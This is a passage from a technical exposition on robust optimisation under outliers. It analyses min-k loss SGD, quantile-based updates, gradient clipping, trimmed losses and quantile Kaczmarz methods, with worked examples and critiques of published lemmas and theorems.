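In regression data, the losses within a group rarely all have the same curvature. Suppose the features x are standard Gaussian, the clean labels are 0 and the outliers' labels are x, so that the losses are x²w² and x²(w − 1)². Among 1,000 features, the largest in absolute value is typically a little above 3 and the smallest around 0.001, so κ is in the millions. Condition 1 then requires an outlier probability below roughly one in a billion, which even a single outlier among the 1,000 samples violates.

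The landscape is much better than that. For k = 2 the surrogate is the expected smaller loss of two random draws, which in the limit of many samples has a closed form for w between 0 and 1:

F̃(w) = m[(1 − ε)²w² + ε²(1 − w)²] + 2ε(1 − ε)h(w),

where m = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363 is the expected smaller of two squared Gaussians, and

h(w) = (1 − w)² − (2/π)[w(1 − w) − (2w − 1)·arctan((1 − w)/w)]

is the expected smaller loss when one draw is clean and the other is an outlier. At ε = 0.3 the surrogate falls from 0.178 at w = 1 to 0.115 at w = 0.7 and 0.091 at w = 0.5, and keeps falling to a single minimum near w = 0.055. A bad minimum appears only at ε ≈ 0.42, well above the two-centre threshold of 0.293.

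This happens because the two groups' losses overlap. Any w fits a clean sample whose feature is close to 0 well, so some clean samples have very small losses even when w is near the outliers' line. These samples receive some of the probability that the two-centre model gives entirely to the outliers. The overlap also hurts the method near w*, where some outliers have small losses. A large curvature ratio therefore invalidates the guarantee but does not necessarily damage the surrogate, which depends more on whether the steep examples are mostly outliers.

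### Clustered and scattered outliers

The outliers in these examples all agree. When they disagree, each one has to compete with the clean samples almost alone.

Suppose the curvatures are still equal, but the outliers form two equal groups, one at 1 and one at −1. To the right of 1/2, the group at 1 has the smallest losses, followed by the clean samples and then the group at −1. With ε = 0.3 and k = 2, the rule selects a sample from the group at 1 with probability 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775 and from the group at −1 with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. The candidate is the difference, 0.255, which is not to the right of 1/2, so there is no bad minimum, whereas a single group produced one at 0.51. In general, the candidate for k = 2 is ε − ε²/2, which is below 1/2 for every ε below 1, so the rule with k = 2 never has a bad minimum for this arrangement.

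The contrast between scattered and clustered outliers is even larger in many dimensions. In this example, w* is at the origin and each outlier's centre is at distance 1 from it, in a direction perpendicular to those of all the other outliers. With equal curvatures, any stationary point is the average of all the centres weighted by their probabilities, so its coordinate in an outlier's direction is that outlier's probability. The stationary point is closer to the outlier's centre than to w*, and the outlier can therefore rank ahead of the clean samples, only if this probability exceeds 1/2. The best-ranked of n examples has probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ, which first exceeds 1/2 at k = 693 when n = 1,000. If 200 of the 1,000 examples are outliers, no bad minimum exists for any k up to 692 when they are scattered in this way, but one exists from k = 4 when they are clustered.

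The outlier fraction alone is a poor guide to the risk of a second minimum, which also depends on whether the outliers cluster. Independent recording errors resemble scattered outliers. Systematic errors, such as those from a sensor with a constant offset, resemble clustered ones, as do the many copies of a single false pattern that an adversary might plant.

Clusters are useful in mixed linear regression, where each sample follows one of several linear rules, the samples are not labeled by rule, and the goal is to recover the rules. Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Iterative Least Trimmed Squares for Mixed Linear Regression*, alternate between selecting a fixed share of the samples with the smallest current losses and refitting to that selection. They prove that, under conditions on the features, the group sizes and the starting point, the fit converges to the rule closest to where it started.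 They count how many samples from other rules enter the selection because their features happen to make their errors small. For Gaussian features and enough samples, that number shrinks in proportion to the fit's distance from the nearest rule divided by its distance from the others, so each refit reduces the number of such samples in the next selection.

This feedback occurs for any rule that enough samples follow. If one rule is the truth and another is a consistent corruption, the algorithm recovers whichever it starts near, and its losses don't indicate which rule is clean. Shen and Sanghavi recover all the rules by trying many starting points, which is sensible when every rule is wanted. Someone who wants only the clean rule still has to choose among the results, for instance by group size.

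### Very large k

As k grows with the dataset fixed, the probability of choosing the best-ranked example tends to 1, and the surrogate tends to the smallest single loss, min fᵢ(w). If all the losses have the same minimum value, every example's optimum is a global minimum of this limit. The ten values would give ten equally deep minima, one at each value. The outlier's minimum and eight of the nine clean ones are not at w*.

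In regression with several parameters, the limit is worse. A single data point supplies one equation, so a whole hyperplane of parameters fits it exactly, and the limiting surrogate is zero on all n hyperplanes. A starting point close to any of them is nearly stationary. Haddock and colleagues saw this when they fitted a cubic polynomial, with four coefficients, to 200 points and added large errors to 5% or 10% of the labels. With k equal to the whole dataset, the min-k rule stalled almost at once, because some example already had a loss near zero and its gradient was negligible. In their logistic regression with 5% of the labels flipped, a large k could even make the loss on the clean examples rise during training. The min-k rule generally did better when it compared fewer examples.

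The quantile rule avoids this limit because the number of examples it accepts grows with k. In the example of two centres with equal curvature, suppose k is the whole dataset and the rule accepts exactly the lowest fraction q of the losses, breaking ties at random. If q is above ε, the set accepted near the outliers' centre contains all the outliers, which make up a share ε/q of it. The candidate minimum is therefore at ε/q, and it is not a bad minimum if q is more than 2ε. Near w*, the accepted set is entirely clean if q is at most 1 − ε. Some q meets both conditions whenever ε is below 1/3.

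Haddock and colleagues prove a general version. Their quantile rule converges to w* from any starting point if the clean samples are noise-free, the accepted and the rejected examples each outnumber the outliers, and the clean samples' curvature is large enough to outweigh the steps on accepted outliers. The min-k rule accepts one example at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover it when there is even one outlier. The min-k rule can still work, since the two-centre example has only the good minimum for small k, but it needs a different kind of proof.

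### Lemma 2: several dimensions

Shah and colleagues attempt such a proof in their Lemma 2. Each clean sample has loss lᵢ‖w − w*‖² and each outlier has loss lᵢ‖w − bᵢ‖², with its own centre bᵢ. Besides the curvature ratio κ, the lemma uses two geometric quantities:

- γ is the distance from w* to the nearest outlier centre divided by the distance to the farthest one. It is 1 when all the outliers are equally far away and close to 0 when one is much farther than another.
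- θ is the largest angle, seen from w*, between the direction of a stationary point w̄ and the direction of any outlier centre.

Let g = (1 + √κ)·cos θ/γ − 1. By the lemma, if g is positive and P̂ ≤ 1/(1 + κg), then every clean sample has a smaller loss at w̄ than every outlier does, for any starting point. When all the outliers share one centre, γ = 1 and θ = 0, so g = √κ and the bound on P̂ is the one in Condition 1.

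A larger κ or a smaller γ increases g and so lowers the permitted outlier probability. Shah and colleagues remark that one very distant outlier is enough to violate the condition, and suggest filtering out such points before training. A larger angle decreases g, so the lemma permits more outliers when some of them lie far from the direction of w̄. However, the lemma takes the cosine from the wrong outlier, so this result does not demonstrate the benefit of scattering.

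### What the proof establishes

If all the losses have equal curvature and all the outliers lie at the same distance D from w*, outlier j has a smaller loss at w̄ than the clean samples when ‖w̄ − w*‖·cos θⱼ exceeds D/2, where θⱼ is the angle at w* between w̄ and the outlier. To show that no outlier has a smaller loss than the clean samples, a proof must rule this out for the outlier with the largest cosine, the one most nearly in line with w̄. The lemma instead uses the smallest cosine, which belongs to the outlier furthest from meeting the condition.

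A small example shows that this breaks the lemma. Let n = 1,000, k = 2, κ = 1 and ε = 0.3. If all 300 outliers share one centre, the lemma requires P̂ ≤ 1/2. P̂ is 0.51, so the lemma correctly gives no guarantee. If one outlier instead lies at an angle of 59°, at the same distance from w*, the lemma uses cos 59° ≈ 0.515, so g falls to 0.03, the limit rises to 0.97 and the condition holds comfortably. But the other 299 outliers have a probability of 1 − 0.701² ≈ 0.509 near their centre, so the bad minimum is still there, 0.509 of the way from w* to the cluster, and the clean samples rank behind 299 outliers. The condition holds only because of the angle of the moved outlier, which has one of the largest losses and almost no influence on the surrogate.

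Shah and colleagues note a trade-off between how wide an outlier's angle can be and whether its loss could still be among the lowest, but they leave it open. When curvatures and distances are equal, a stationary point is never farther than D from w*, so an outlier can rank ahead of the clean samples only if its cosine exceeds 1/2, an angle below 60°. Outliers at wider angles can be ignored when checking for a bad minimum, but they cannot be used to relax the condition for the other outliers.

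The proof has other gaps. It sets the gradient to zero at w̄ but takes the probabilities from a distant point, where it assumes that the outliers have the smallest losses. It also treats the set where a clean loss equals an outlier loss as a flat boundary. With unequal curvatures, that set is a sphere around the centre of the steeper loss, so if the clean loss is steeper, a point can be on the clean sample's side of the flat boundary and still fit the outlier better. Finally, the proof relies on repeating the argument recursively for the remaining orderings but does not carry this out.

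Replacing the cosine by 1, its largest possible value, repairs all of this, and the proof then needs no recursion. Let D_min and D_max be the distances from w* to the nearest and farthest outlier centres. A stationary point is an average of w* and the outlier centres, weighted by probability times curvature. The ratio of the outliers' total weight to the clean samples' is at most R = κP̂/(1 − P̂), whatever the ordering, so

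‖w̄ − w*‖ ≤ D_max·R/(1 + R).

By the triangle inequality, w̄ is at least D_min − ‖w̄ − w*‖ from every outlier centre. Every clean loss is therefore smaller than every outlier loss if

(1 + √κ)·‖w̄ − w*‖ < D_min.

Combining the two inequalities gives the lemma's condition with cos θ = 1 (and a strict inequality). For k = 2, it guarantees that there is no bad minimum up to these outlier fractions:

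| γ | κ = 1 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The dependence on γ is mostly a weakness of the bound. The bound combines the highest probabilities with the longest distance, although a distant outlier usually has the largest loss and so the lowest probability. Suppose 900 clean samples are at 0, 99 outliers are at 1 and a single outlier is at 1,000, all with equal curvature. With k = 2, P̂ is 0.19, while the condition requires a value below 1/2,000. But checking each ordering along the line shows only one minimum, at w = 0.011. Plain SGD would end at 1.1, beyond the cluster. An adversary trying to create a bad minimum is better off adding another point to a cluster than placing one extremely far away.

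Shah and colleagues call the lemma a very strong worst-case guarantee because it holds from any initialisation. Under the corrected condition, no stationary point ranks an outlier ahead of a clean sample, so their description is fair for the stationary points, and no starting point can lead to a bad minimum. But the guarantee is about the average step, and a run with a fixed step size keeps fluctuating around wherever the average step leads.

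The guarantee also requires the clean samples to share one exact optimum, and every loss to curve equally in all directions. Linear regression with two or more features fails the second requirement, because the loss (y − x·w)² doesn't change when w moves at right angles to x. The smallest curvature is zero and κ is infinite, so the lemma guarantees nothing for the most common use of squared loss, at any outlier fraction. Shah and colleagues say that when the lemma's condition fails, the outcome depends on where training starts.

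## How strongly outliers still pull, and how selective to be

Even a run that avoids every bad minimum usually does not end exactly at the clean optimum w*, because the min-k rule occasionally selects an outlier and the resulting step pulls w away. The remaining error depends on how often this happens and how strongly the clean samples pull w back. A larger k makes outlier steps rarer but also weakens the pull of the clean samples.

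### The balance near the clean optimum

Consider the region around w* in which every clean sample has a smaller loss than every outlier. On noise-free data such a region always exists, because only the clean samples reach their minimum loss at w*. Inside it, the min-k rule steps on an outlier with probability εᵏ. At a stationary point w̄ in this region the two groups balance:

Σ_clean pᵢ∇fᵢ(w̄) = −Σ_outliers pⱼ∇fⱼ(w̄).

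If no outlier's gradient is longer than G, the right-hand side has length at most εᵏG. The clean samples pull back harder the farther away w is, in the sense that for some λ > 0 their weighted gradient satisfies Σ_clean pᵢ∇fᵢ(w)·(w − w*) ≥ λ‖w − w*‖². Taking the inner product of both sides of the balance with w̄ − w* gives

‖w̄ − w*‖ ≤ εᵏG/λ.

This bound is Lemma 4 of Shah and colleagues. It is exact in the two-centre example, where the good minimum lies at εᵏ. They state it for any stationary point, but the proof requires the outlier probability to be εᵏ, so the bound holds only inside the region and fails at bad minima.

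Plain SGD steps on outliers with probability ε instead of εᵏ, so one would expect it to end farther away. Theorem 2 of Shah and colleagues makes this claim for small enough ε and large enough k:

‖w̄_min-k − w*‖ < α‖w̄_SGD − w*‖, with α = (1 − ε)Lεᵏ⁻¹/λ,

where L is the largest curvature of any example's loss. The proof needs to know that SGD ends at least some distance from w*, and Lemma 3 supplies this in the form εG < (1 − ε)L‖w̄_SGD − w*‖. But the proof of Lemma 3 bounds the outliers' total gradient only from above, and the lemma is false when outliers cancel. Put the clean samples at 0, half the outliers at 1 and the other half at −1, all with equal curvature. SGD then ends exactly at w* = 0. The min-k rule with k = 2 and ε = 0.3 ends at 0.045 or −0.045, because whichever group is slightly nearer has slightly smaller losses and gets more of the steps. SGD does better in this example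 for every ε and every k ≥ 2, though not by much.

The theorem is easily repaired by assuming that the average outlier gradient at the SGD solution has length at least g. The same argument then works with α multiplied by G/g. This factor is close to 1 when the outlier gradients all point in the same direction and grows without limit as they cancel. The comparison therefore favours the min-k rule most when the gradients align, which is also when the outliers are most likely to create a bad minimum.

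### The clean pull weakens too

Theorem 2 seems to promise an error that shrinks exponentially in k, but λ depends on k as well. Shah and colleagues suggest a crude lower bound for it, which is the smallest selection probability times the strong convexity of the total loss. Near w*, the clean sample with the largest loss has rank (1 − ε)n, so its selection probability is

((εn + 1)ᵏ − (εn)ᵏ)/nᵏ ≈ kεᵏ⁻¹/n.

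If the average clean loss is μ-strongly convex, this gives λ ≥ kεᵏ⁻¹(1 − ε)μ, approximately. The powers of ε then cancel, leaving

‖w̄ − w*‖ ≤ εG/(k(1 − ε)μ) and α = L/(kμ).

With this bound, α is below 1 only if k exceeds L/μ, the condition number of the clean loss. If the condition number is 100, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when k is above 100. Its statement refers to a "large enough k" without giving this threshold.

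The crude bound is often far too pessimistic, but it is close to the truth when the clean samples that determine w are also the ones with the largest losses. Suppose 690 of 1,000 samples are clean but have zero loss at every w, 10 are clean with loss w², and 300 are outliers with loss (w − 1,000)²/10,000. SGD ends at w = 2.99, and the min-k rule has a good minimum at 1.47 for k = 2 and at 0.26 for k = 10. The table compares the improvement over SGD with that in the two-centre example, which also has 30% outliers.

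| k | Two centres: SGD error divided by min-k error | Ten informative samples: SGD error divided by min-k error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 51,000 | 11.6 |

With only ten informative samples, the error falls roughly as 1/k, because the rule avoids these samples almost as much as it avoids the outliers. For k = 2, there is a second minimum at w = 88, where the outliers rank ahead of the ten informative samples. A run that starts there ends about thirty times farther from w* than SGD does.

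A larger k reduces the outliers' pull near w*, but makes bad minima more likely and deeper farther away. In the two-centre example with 20% outliers, k = 4 is enough to create a bad minimum. Shah and colleagues note both effects and conclude that k should be tuned, since ε is normally unknown.

They add that exact recovery of w* requires k ≥ nε + 1, so that every set of draws includes a clean sample. This is right for draws without replacement, but they analyse draws with replacement, where all k can be outliers however large k is. In either case, pursuing exact recovery is not worthwhile. With 1,000 examples and 10% outliers, it requires 101 loss evaluations per step, while k = 5 already reduces the probability of drawing only outliers to 0.00001. At k = 101, an outlier fraction of only 0.7% is enough to produce a bad minimum when the two clusters have equal curvature.

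### Slower steps, and noise

A bound on a single step shows how selectivity affects speed. Expanding the squared distance to w* after a step on example i gives

‖w − η∇fᵢ(w) − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η∇fᵢ(w)·(w − w*) + η²‖∇fᵢ(w)‖².

For clean samples without noise, the middle term reduces the distance, and for small η it outweighs the last one. For an outlier, convexity limits the middle term to 2η(fᵢ(w*) − fᵢ(w)), which is positive when the current w fits the outlier better than w* does. Averaging over the selection probabilities gives the noise-free case of Theorem 3 of Shah and colleagues, apart from a further non-negative term in their version:

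E‖w₊ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − ψ)‖w − w*‖² + ηR,

ψ = 2η(1 − ηL)Λ·p_min,

R = Σ_outliers pⱼ(η‖∇fⱼ(w)‖² + 2(fⱼ(w*) − fⱼ(w))).

Here w₊ is the next w, Λ is the strong convexity of the total clean loss, and p_min is the smallest selection probability of any clean sample. R measures the harm from outliers, and near w* it shrinks as k grows because the probabilities in it add up to εᵏ. But ψ, the guaranteed progress per step, also shrinks. Shah and colleagues describe p_min as not too small because it excludes the outliers. But with 10% outliers, p_min is 5 times smaller than SGD's 1/n for k = 2, about 33 times smaller for k = 3, and 2,000 times smaller for k = 5.

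A corollary gives conditions under which the min-k rule with k = 2 has a better one-step bound than SGD. The clean samples must all rank ahead of the outliers and make up at most half the data. With k = 2, only the better-ranked half of the examples are more likely to be selected than under SGD, and the proof requires every clean sample to be in that half. The corollary therefore does not cover the usual case, in which most samples are clean.

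Noise adds an error that smaller steps do not remove. At w* the clean gradients sum to zero under equal weights, but the min-k rule weights them unequally, and the weighted sum is generally not zero. Suppose 70% of the samples are at 0, 30% are at 1, and all are clean. Then w* is their mean, 0.3, and SGD converges to it. The min-k rule with k = 2 ends at 0.09 or at 0.51, exactly as it would if the 30% were errors, because a legitimate minority and a cluster of outliers at the same point have the same losses.

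In their regression experiments, Shah and colleagues drew Gaussian features, gave one feature a larger variance than the others to control the conditioning, and varied the outlier fraction. They ran SGD and the min-k rule with k = 2, both without noise and with label noise of variance 1. Once the errors stopped falling, they measured the distance from w* to a moving average of the parameters. Further runs used 10 to 50 features, several values of k, and a rule that updates on the drawn sample with the median loss. The min-k rule generally ended closest to w*, and a larger k made it more robust but slower. This agrees with the local analysis, and it held in problems where the guarantee against bad minima does not apply. But the outliers in the further runs came from a standard normal distribution, so they had no common pattern for a bad minimum to fit, and the experiments provide little evidence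 about clustered corruption.

### Accepting a fraction of the losses

In the min-k rule, a larger k gives better information about which losses are small, but it also forces the rule to update on a more extreme example. The quantile rule of Haddock and colleagues separates these two effects. It uses k to set how many different examples it compares and q to set what fraction it accepts, so it keeps the qk examples with the smallest losses. The accepted set is new at every step, so a rejected example can be accepted later.

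If s examples are outliers, the main theorem requires s < qk and s < k − qk, so that both the accepted and the rejected examples include some clean ones. Together, these conditions imply k > 2s. With 200 examples and ten outliers, k = 28 and q = 0.5 are enough for a model with four coefficients, because at least four accepted examples are then clean. With 5,000 mislabelled images among 50,000, each step would need more than 10,000 loss evaluations.

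The method can still converge exactly to w* when the accepted set contains outliers, because their gradients shrink as w approaches w*. At most s of the k − qk rejected examples are outliers, so at least one is clean. Without noise, a clean sample's loss is at most (L_G/2)‖w − w*‖², where L_G is the largest curvature among the clean samples. No accepted loss exceeds a rejected one, so this bound also applies to accepted outliers. A non-negative function with curvature at most L satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf. An accepted outlier's gradient norm is therefore at most χ‖w − w*‖, where χ = √(L_O·L_G) and L_O is the largest curvature among the outliers.

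Let ρ = s/(qk), which is the largest possible share of outliers in the accepted set, and let μ be the smallest strong convexity of the average loss over any qk − s clean samples. Theorem 1 of Haddock and colleagues states that if μ > ρχ/(1 − ρ) and the step size is small enough, the expected squared distance to w* shrinks at every step by at least the factor

(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ημ + η²μL_G) + ρ(1 + ηχ)² < 1.

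The first part is the progress from clean steps, and the second is the worst damage from accepted outliers. This holds from any starting point, so there are no bad minima under these conditions.

The published χ is larger than the one above because the way it averages over all the rejected clean samples introduces a factor of up to √(k/ν), where ν = k − qk − s. When all the curvatures are equal and k = n, the published condition allows about 19% outliers at the best q, while the simpler argument allows up to one third, which is also the limit in the two-centre landscape.

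Curvature matters much more when the problem is badly conditioned. If L_O = L_G and L_G/μ is 100, even the sharper condition limits ρ to just under 1%. In the logistic regression that Haddock and colleagues tested, the guaranteed μ is 0.005 and comes entirely from the regulariser, a penalty on large parameters. A typical data point has a curvature bound of about 2.25, so even one outlier among the 200 points violates the theorem's conditions. They say that most of their experiments fall outside its quantitative conditions.

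### Small samples and the choice of q

When k is below 2s, a sample can contain so many outliers that the counting argument fails. Theorem 2 of Haddock and colleagues instead assumes that the chance of stepping on an outlier is at most π, that the root-mean-square length of an outlier's gradient is at most G, and that clean steps have average curvature μ. The expected squared distance then shrinks to a fixed floor instead of to zero, provided that

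(1 − π)(2η − η²L_G)μ > π.

For small η, this condition requires π to be below about 2ημ, which oddly means that a run with smaller steps would need to select outliers less often. The requirement comes from a loose inequality in the proof, which allows each outlier step to up to double the squared distance regardless of step size. Splitting the outlier term in proportion to the step size removes the condition, and for small steps the limiting distance becomes at most πG/((1 − π)μ). This is the same balance as in Lemma 4, with π in place of εᵏ.

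To estimate π, Haddock and colleagues assume a warm start, in which w stays in the region where every clean loss is below every outlier loss. The rule can then step on an outlier only if fewer than qk of the k draws are clean, so for q < 1 − ε

π ≤ exp(−2k(1 − ε − q)²).

For k = 10, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this gives 0.04, but the exact probability in a large dataset is only 0.00003. The table lists exact values for other choices of q and shows how often the rule uses the worst-fitting clean sample.

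| q (k = 10, ε = 0.1) | Chance that a step uses an outlier | Use of the worst-fitting clean sample, relative to SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (min-k rule) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 1 (plain SGD) | 0.1 | 1 |

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.7 is usually a good tradeoff. The outlier probability rises from negligible to 0.2%, still 50 times lower than SGD's, but the rule uses the worst-fitting clean sample several million times as often. Raising k at a fixed q below 1 − ε reduces π exponentially without lowering the guaranteed curvature, so the only drawback of a larger sample is the extra loss evaluations.

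### The quantile experiments

Haddock and colleagues compared SGD, the min-k rule and the quantile rule on three kinds of problem, each with 200 points:

- Cubic polynomial regression on inputs between −3 and 3, with or without label noise of standard deviation 0.3. To create outliers they added errors with mean 0 and variance 100 to some labels.
- Logistic regression on two Gaussian clouds centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with flipped labels as outliers.
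- The same classification problem with the hinge loss, which is zero once a point is far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

The main comparisons used k = 200 and q = 1 − ε. With 5% and 10% of the polynomial labels corrupted, the quantile rule approached the true coefficients faster than SGD and ended closer to them. At 10%, its curve almost matched the true one. It also beat SGD in logistic regression with 1% or 10% of the labels flipped and in the hinge problem with 1% or 5% flipped, including when all the flipped labels came from one class. In some of the hinge cases, though, the two methods' boundaries looked much the same.

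They then tried q from 0.05 to 1 with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% outliers, averaging 100 runs of 10,000 steps for each setting. The best q was close to 1 − ε in every problem. This is because, when k = n and the outliers rank last, the method with q = 1 − ε accepts exactly the clean samples, each with equal probability, and so becomes SGD on clean data. That also removes the bias that unequal weights cause under noise. Theorem 1 doesn't quite cover this case, because the number of rejected examples equals s and all of them may be outliers. In logistic regression, choosing q too low did less damage than choosing it slightly too high, so a lower q is probably safer there when ε is known only roughly.

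With k = 200, the min-k rule stalled on examples that the model already fitted almost perfectly. A step on such an example improves its fit further, so the rule tends to select it again. In the hinge problem, the clean loss rose during training. Once any example has zero hinge loss, the rule selects such an example, and its only gradient comes from the regulariser. Each step then shrinks the parameters by 0.01% at these settings, and 10,000 such steps in a row would shrink them by about 63%.

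These comparisons are unfair to a rule designed for small k, so Haddock and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal number of loss evaluations, with 5% outliers. The min-k rule used k = 2, 5 or 10, while the quantile rule used 200 evaluations per step. On noise-free polynomials, the min-k rule with k = 5 did best. With noise, the quantile rule had the smallest parameter error. In logistic regression, the min-k rule improved quickly at first, but the quantile rule eventually reached lower values, as it did with the hinge loss. The quantile rule is therefore better mainly in final accuracy on noisy problems. None of these tests included corrupted input features, so they do not cover leverage points.

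### The origin in linear systems

The quantile rule generalises a method for solving large systems of linear equations. The Kaczmarz method takes one equation a·x = b at a time and projects the current x onto the set of points that satisfy it. If a has length 1, this is an SGD step of size 1 on the loss ½(a·x − b)². If the equations are chosen at random, the method converges linearly when the system has a solution, but a single badly corrupted equation can repeatedly move x far from the solution.

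An early remedy ran several rounds of randomized Kaczmarz and treated the equations with the largest residuals |a·x − b| as corrupted. According to *On Block Accelerations of Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Corrupted Systems* (2022), this approach allowed only very few corrupted equations and led to the quantile version, which projects onto an equation only if its residual is below the q-quantile. Steinerberger (2021), in *Quantile-Based Random Kaczmarz for corrupted linear systems of equations*, summarises the original guarantee, which holds for errors of any size in certain tall random systems if the corrupted fraction is below both c₁q² and 1 − q for some constant c₁.

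Those guarantees require computing the quantile from every equation at every step, which defeats the purpose of a method that uses one equation at a time. In *On the Subsample Size of Quantile-Based Randomized Kaczmarz*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a random subsample of about log T/log(1/ε) equations is enough for linear convergence over T steps, up to a constant factor, and that a substantially smaller one can fail completely. The threshold becomes dangerously high only if a fixed share of the subsample is corrupted. The chance of this falls exponentially with the subsample's size, but it must not happen in any of the T steps, because one bad projection can move x arbitrarily far.

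This is far less than the k > 2s that Theorem 1 requires for general losses. However, Cai and colleagues use the subsample only to set the threshold, and they draw the candidate equation from the whole system. Their result suggests that small samples may also work for other losses, but their proof relies on rows spread evenly in all directions, which a general dataset may not have.

Here too, updates on nearly solved equations make slow progress. *Reverse Quantile-RK and its Application to Quantile-RK* (Battaglia and Ma, 2024) uses quantile information to accelerate the Kaczmarz method on consistent systems, and combines this with the robust quantile method without increasing the order of computational complexity.

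### Limiting the size of each step

Gradient clipping doesn't change how examples are selected, but it limits how far any one example can move w. It replaces the gradient g by g·min(1, τ/‖g‖), which shortens any gradient longer than the threshold τ to length τ. Outliers still receive a share ε of the steps. If no clean gradient is longer than τ near w*, the same balance as before gives an error of at most ετ/((1 − ε)μ), which is proportional to ε instead of εᵏ.

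In exchange, clipping gives a better landscape, at least in linear regression. *When Momentum Helps Polyak--Ruppert Averaging* (2026) shows that the clipped gradient of squared loss is the gradient of a Huber loss with threshold τ/‖x‖, where x is the example's feature vector. That loss is convex, so it has no bad minima. In the example of nine values near 0 and one at 100, clipping at τ = 1 moves the SGD solution from 10 to 0.056, regardless of the starting point, and it would still be 0.056 if the tenth value were 1,000. For other losses, clipping changes the lengths of the gradients so that the clipped step is generally not the gradient of any function, and there is then no surrogate objective whose minima one could count.

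The dependence on ‖x‖ matters for leverage points. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) points out that an ordinary Huber loss, with one threshold for all examples, limits the residual but not the features that multiply it. An outlier with huge features can therefore still cause a huge step, which clipping the whole gradient prevents.

Choosing the threshold takes as much care as choosing k or q. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies a related clipping scheme for combining gradients from several computers, some of which may send false ones. A very high threshold gives the ordinary average, with no robustness, while a threshold near zero leaves the estimate where it started. The theoretically justified threshold depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which the user does not know.

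In *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, Merad and Gaïffas (2023) set the clipping threshold at a quantile of the clean gradients' lengths, which they estimate in practice from recent gradients. A random share ε of the gradients may be arbitrary and may depend on the current w. For strongly convex objectives, they prove that the method converges from any start to a stable distribution around w*. Its typical error is of order √ε when the clean noise has finite variance, and gets closer to order ε as higher moments become finite. This again requires a condition on curvature. In the simplest case, where the spread of the noise does not grow with distance from w*, the condition is (1 − ε)²μ > εL at the recommended quantile, so a condition number of 100 limits ε to just under 1%. The limit for the quantile rule is almost the same.

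Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, allow a stronger adversary, who sees each gradient before deciding whether to replace it and may replace a share ε of them. With a fixed threshold and a step size that decreases linearly, they bound the excess loss of the final parameters. For convex objectives and noise of variance at most σ², the bound approaches

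1024LR²ε + 256σR√ε

in a long run, where R is a known limit on the starting distance to the optimum. The constants are very large. At the starting point the excess loss is at most LR²/2, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 1 in 2,000. The order of the noise term is more useful, because Jiang and colleagues prove that no algorithm using stochastic gradients can improve on σR√ε by more than a constant factor in the worst case, as long as LR is large enough compared with σ√ε.

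The min-k rule's εᵏ is consistent with this lower bound because it holds when the clean gradients vanish at w* and all outliers have larger losses than the clean samples. When the clean data are noisy, an adversary can hide its replacements among the rare large gradients from clean samples. Avoiding large losses or clipping large gradients then removes some information about w* along with the corruption.

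## Trimming and refitting: when every stationary point is close to the truth

The min-k and quantile rules use a random draw to judge which losses are small. Trimming ranks the whole dataset instead. If it discards a share β of the examples, the trimmed loss is

T(w) = f₍₁₎(w) + f₍₂₎(w) + … + f₍ₕ₎(w), with h = (1 − β)n,

which is also the smallest total loss at w over all subsets of h examples. This objective can have bad local minima too. But for regression with a small share of wrong labels, every stationary point of the trimmed loss provably lies close to the truth, even with many features of unequal size, where the guarantees for the min-k rule are empty.

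### Keep, refit, repeat

The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the set S of h examples with the smallest losses at the current w, then refits the model to S alone, which gives a new w′. As with Maurer and colleagues' algorithm for rank-weighted losses, neither step can raise the objective:

T(w′) ≤ Σ_S fᵢ(w′) ≤ Σ_S fᵢ(w) = T(w).

The first inequality holds because the smallest total at w′ is taken over all the subsets, including S, and the second because w′ is the best fit to S. There are finitely many subsets, and the algorithm can't return to one after the loss has fallen, so it stops after finitely many rounds. The w where it stops is a fixed point, meaning that w is the best fit to the h examples with the smallest losses at w.

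A fixed point need not be the global minimum. Suppose 60 clean samples are at 0, 40 outliers are at 1, the loss is the squared distance, and the algorithm keeps 60 examples. Starting from w = 1, it keeps all the outliers and 20 clean samples, and refits to their mean, 2/3. The outliers are still nearer than the clean samples, so the next round keeps the same number from each group and w stays at 2/3. The trimmed loss is 13.3 at w = 2/3 and zero at w = 0.

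When β = ε, this trap exists only if ε is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to the quantile rule when it compares all the examples, because the two methods then share an objective. Trimming too much makes the trap more likely. For example, with 20% outliers, discarding more than 60% of the data creates one.

Algorithms for differences of convex functions also apply to the trimmed loss, but they can stop at worse points than refitting does. *RA-DCA* (Niu, 2026) gives an example that is, up to a constant, the trimmed loss of two data points at 1 and −1 when only one is kept. The two points tie at w = 0, and an algorithm that averages their gradients stays there, at the local maximum between the two minima. An algorithm that picks either point reaches a minimum in one step, and refitting always picks one subset. Niu also notes that handling ties well helps little when the main difficulty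 is choosing a starting point.

### Solving the problem exactly

Fitting every subset would find the global minimum, but there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to discard 10 of 100 examples. The problem is NP-hard in general, though its geometry helps when there are few features. Meng and colleagues solve a version in which each discarded example adds a fixed penalty μ to the objective, so the number discarded depends on the data. An example's residual is its recorded label minus the prediction, and discarding the example lowers the objective when half the squared residual exceeds μ. For each example, the parameters at which half the squared residual equals μ form two parallel hyperplanes. With n examples and p features, the 2n hyperplanes divide the parameter space into on the order of nᵖ regions. Within each region the kept set is constant, so the problem is ordinary least squares.

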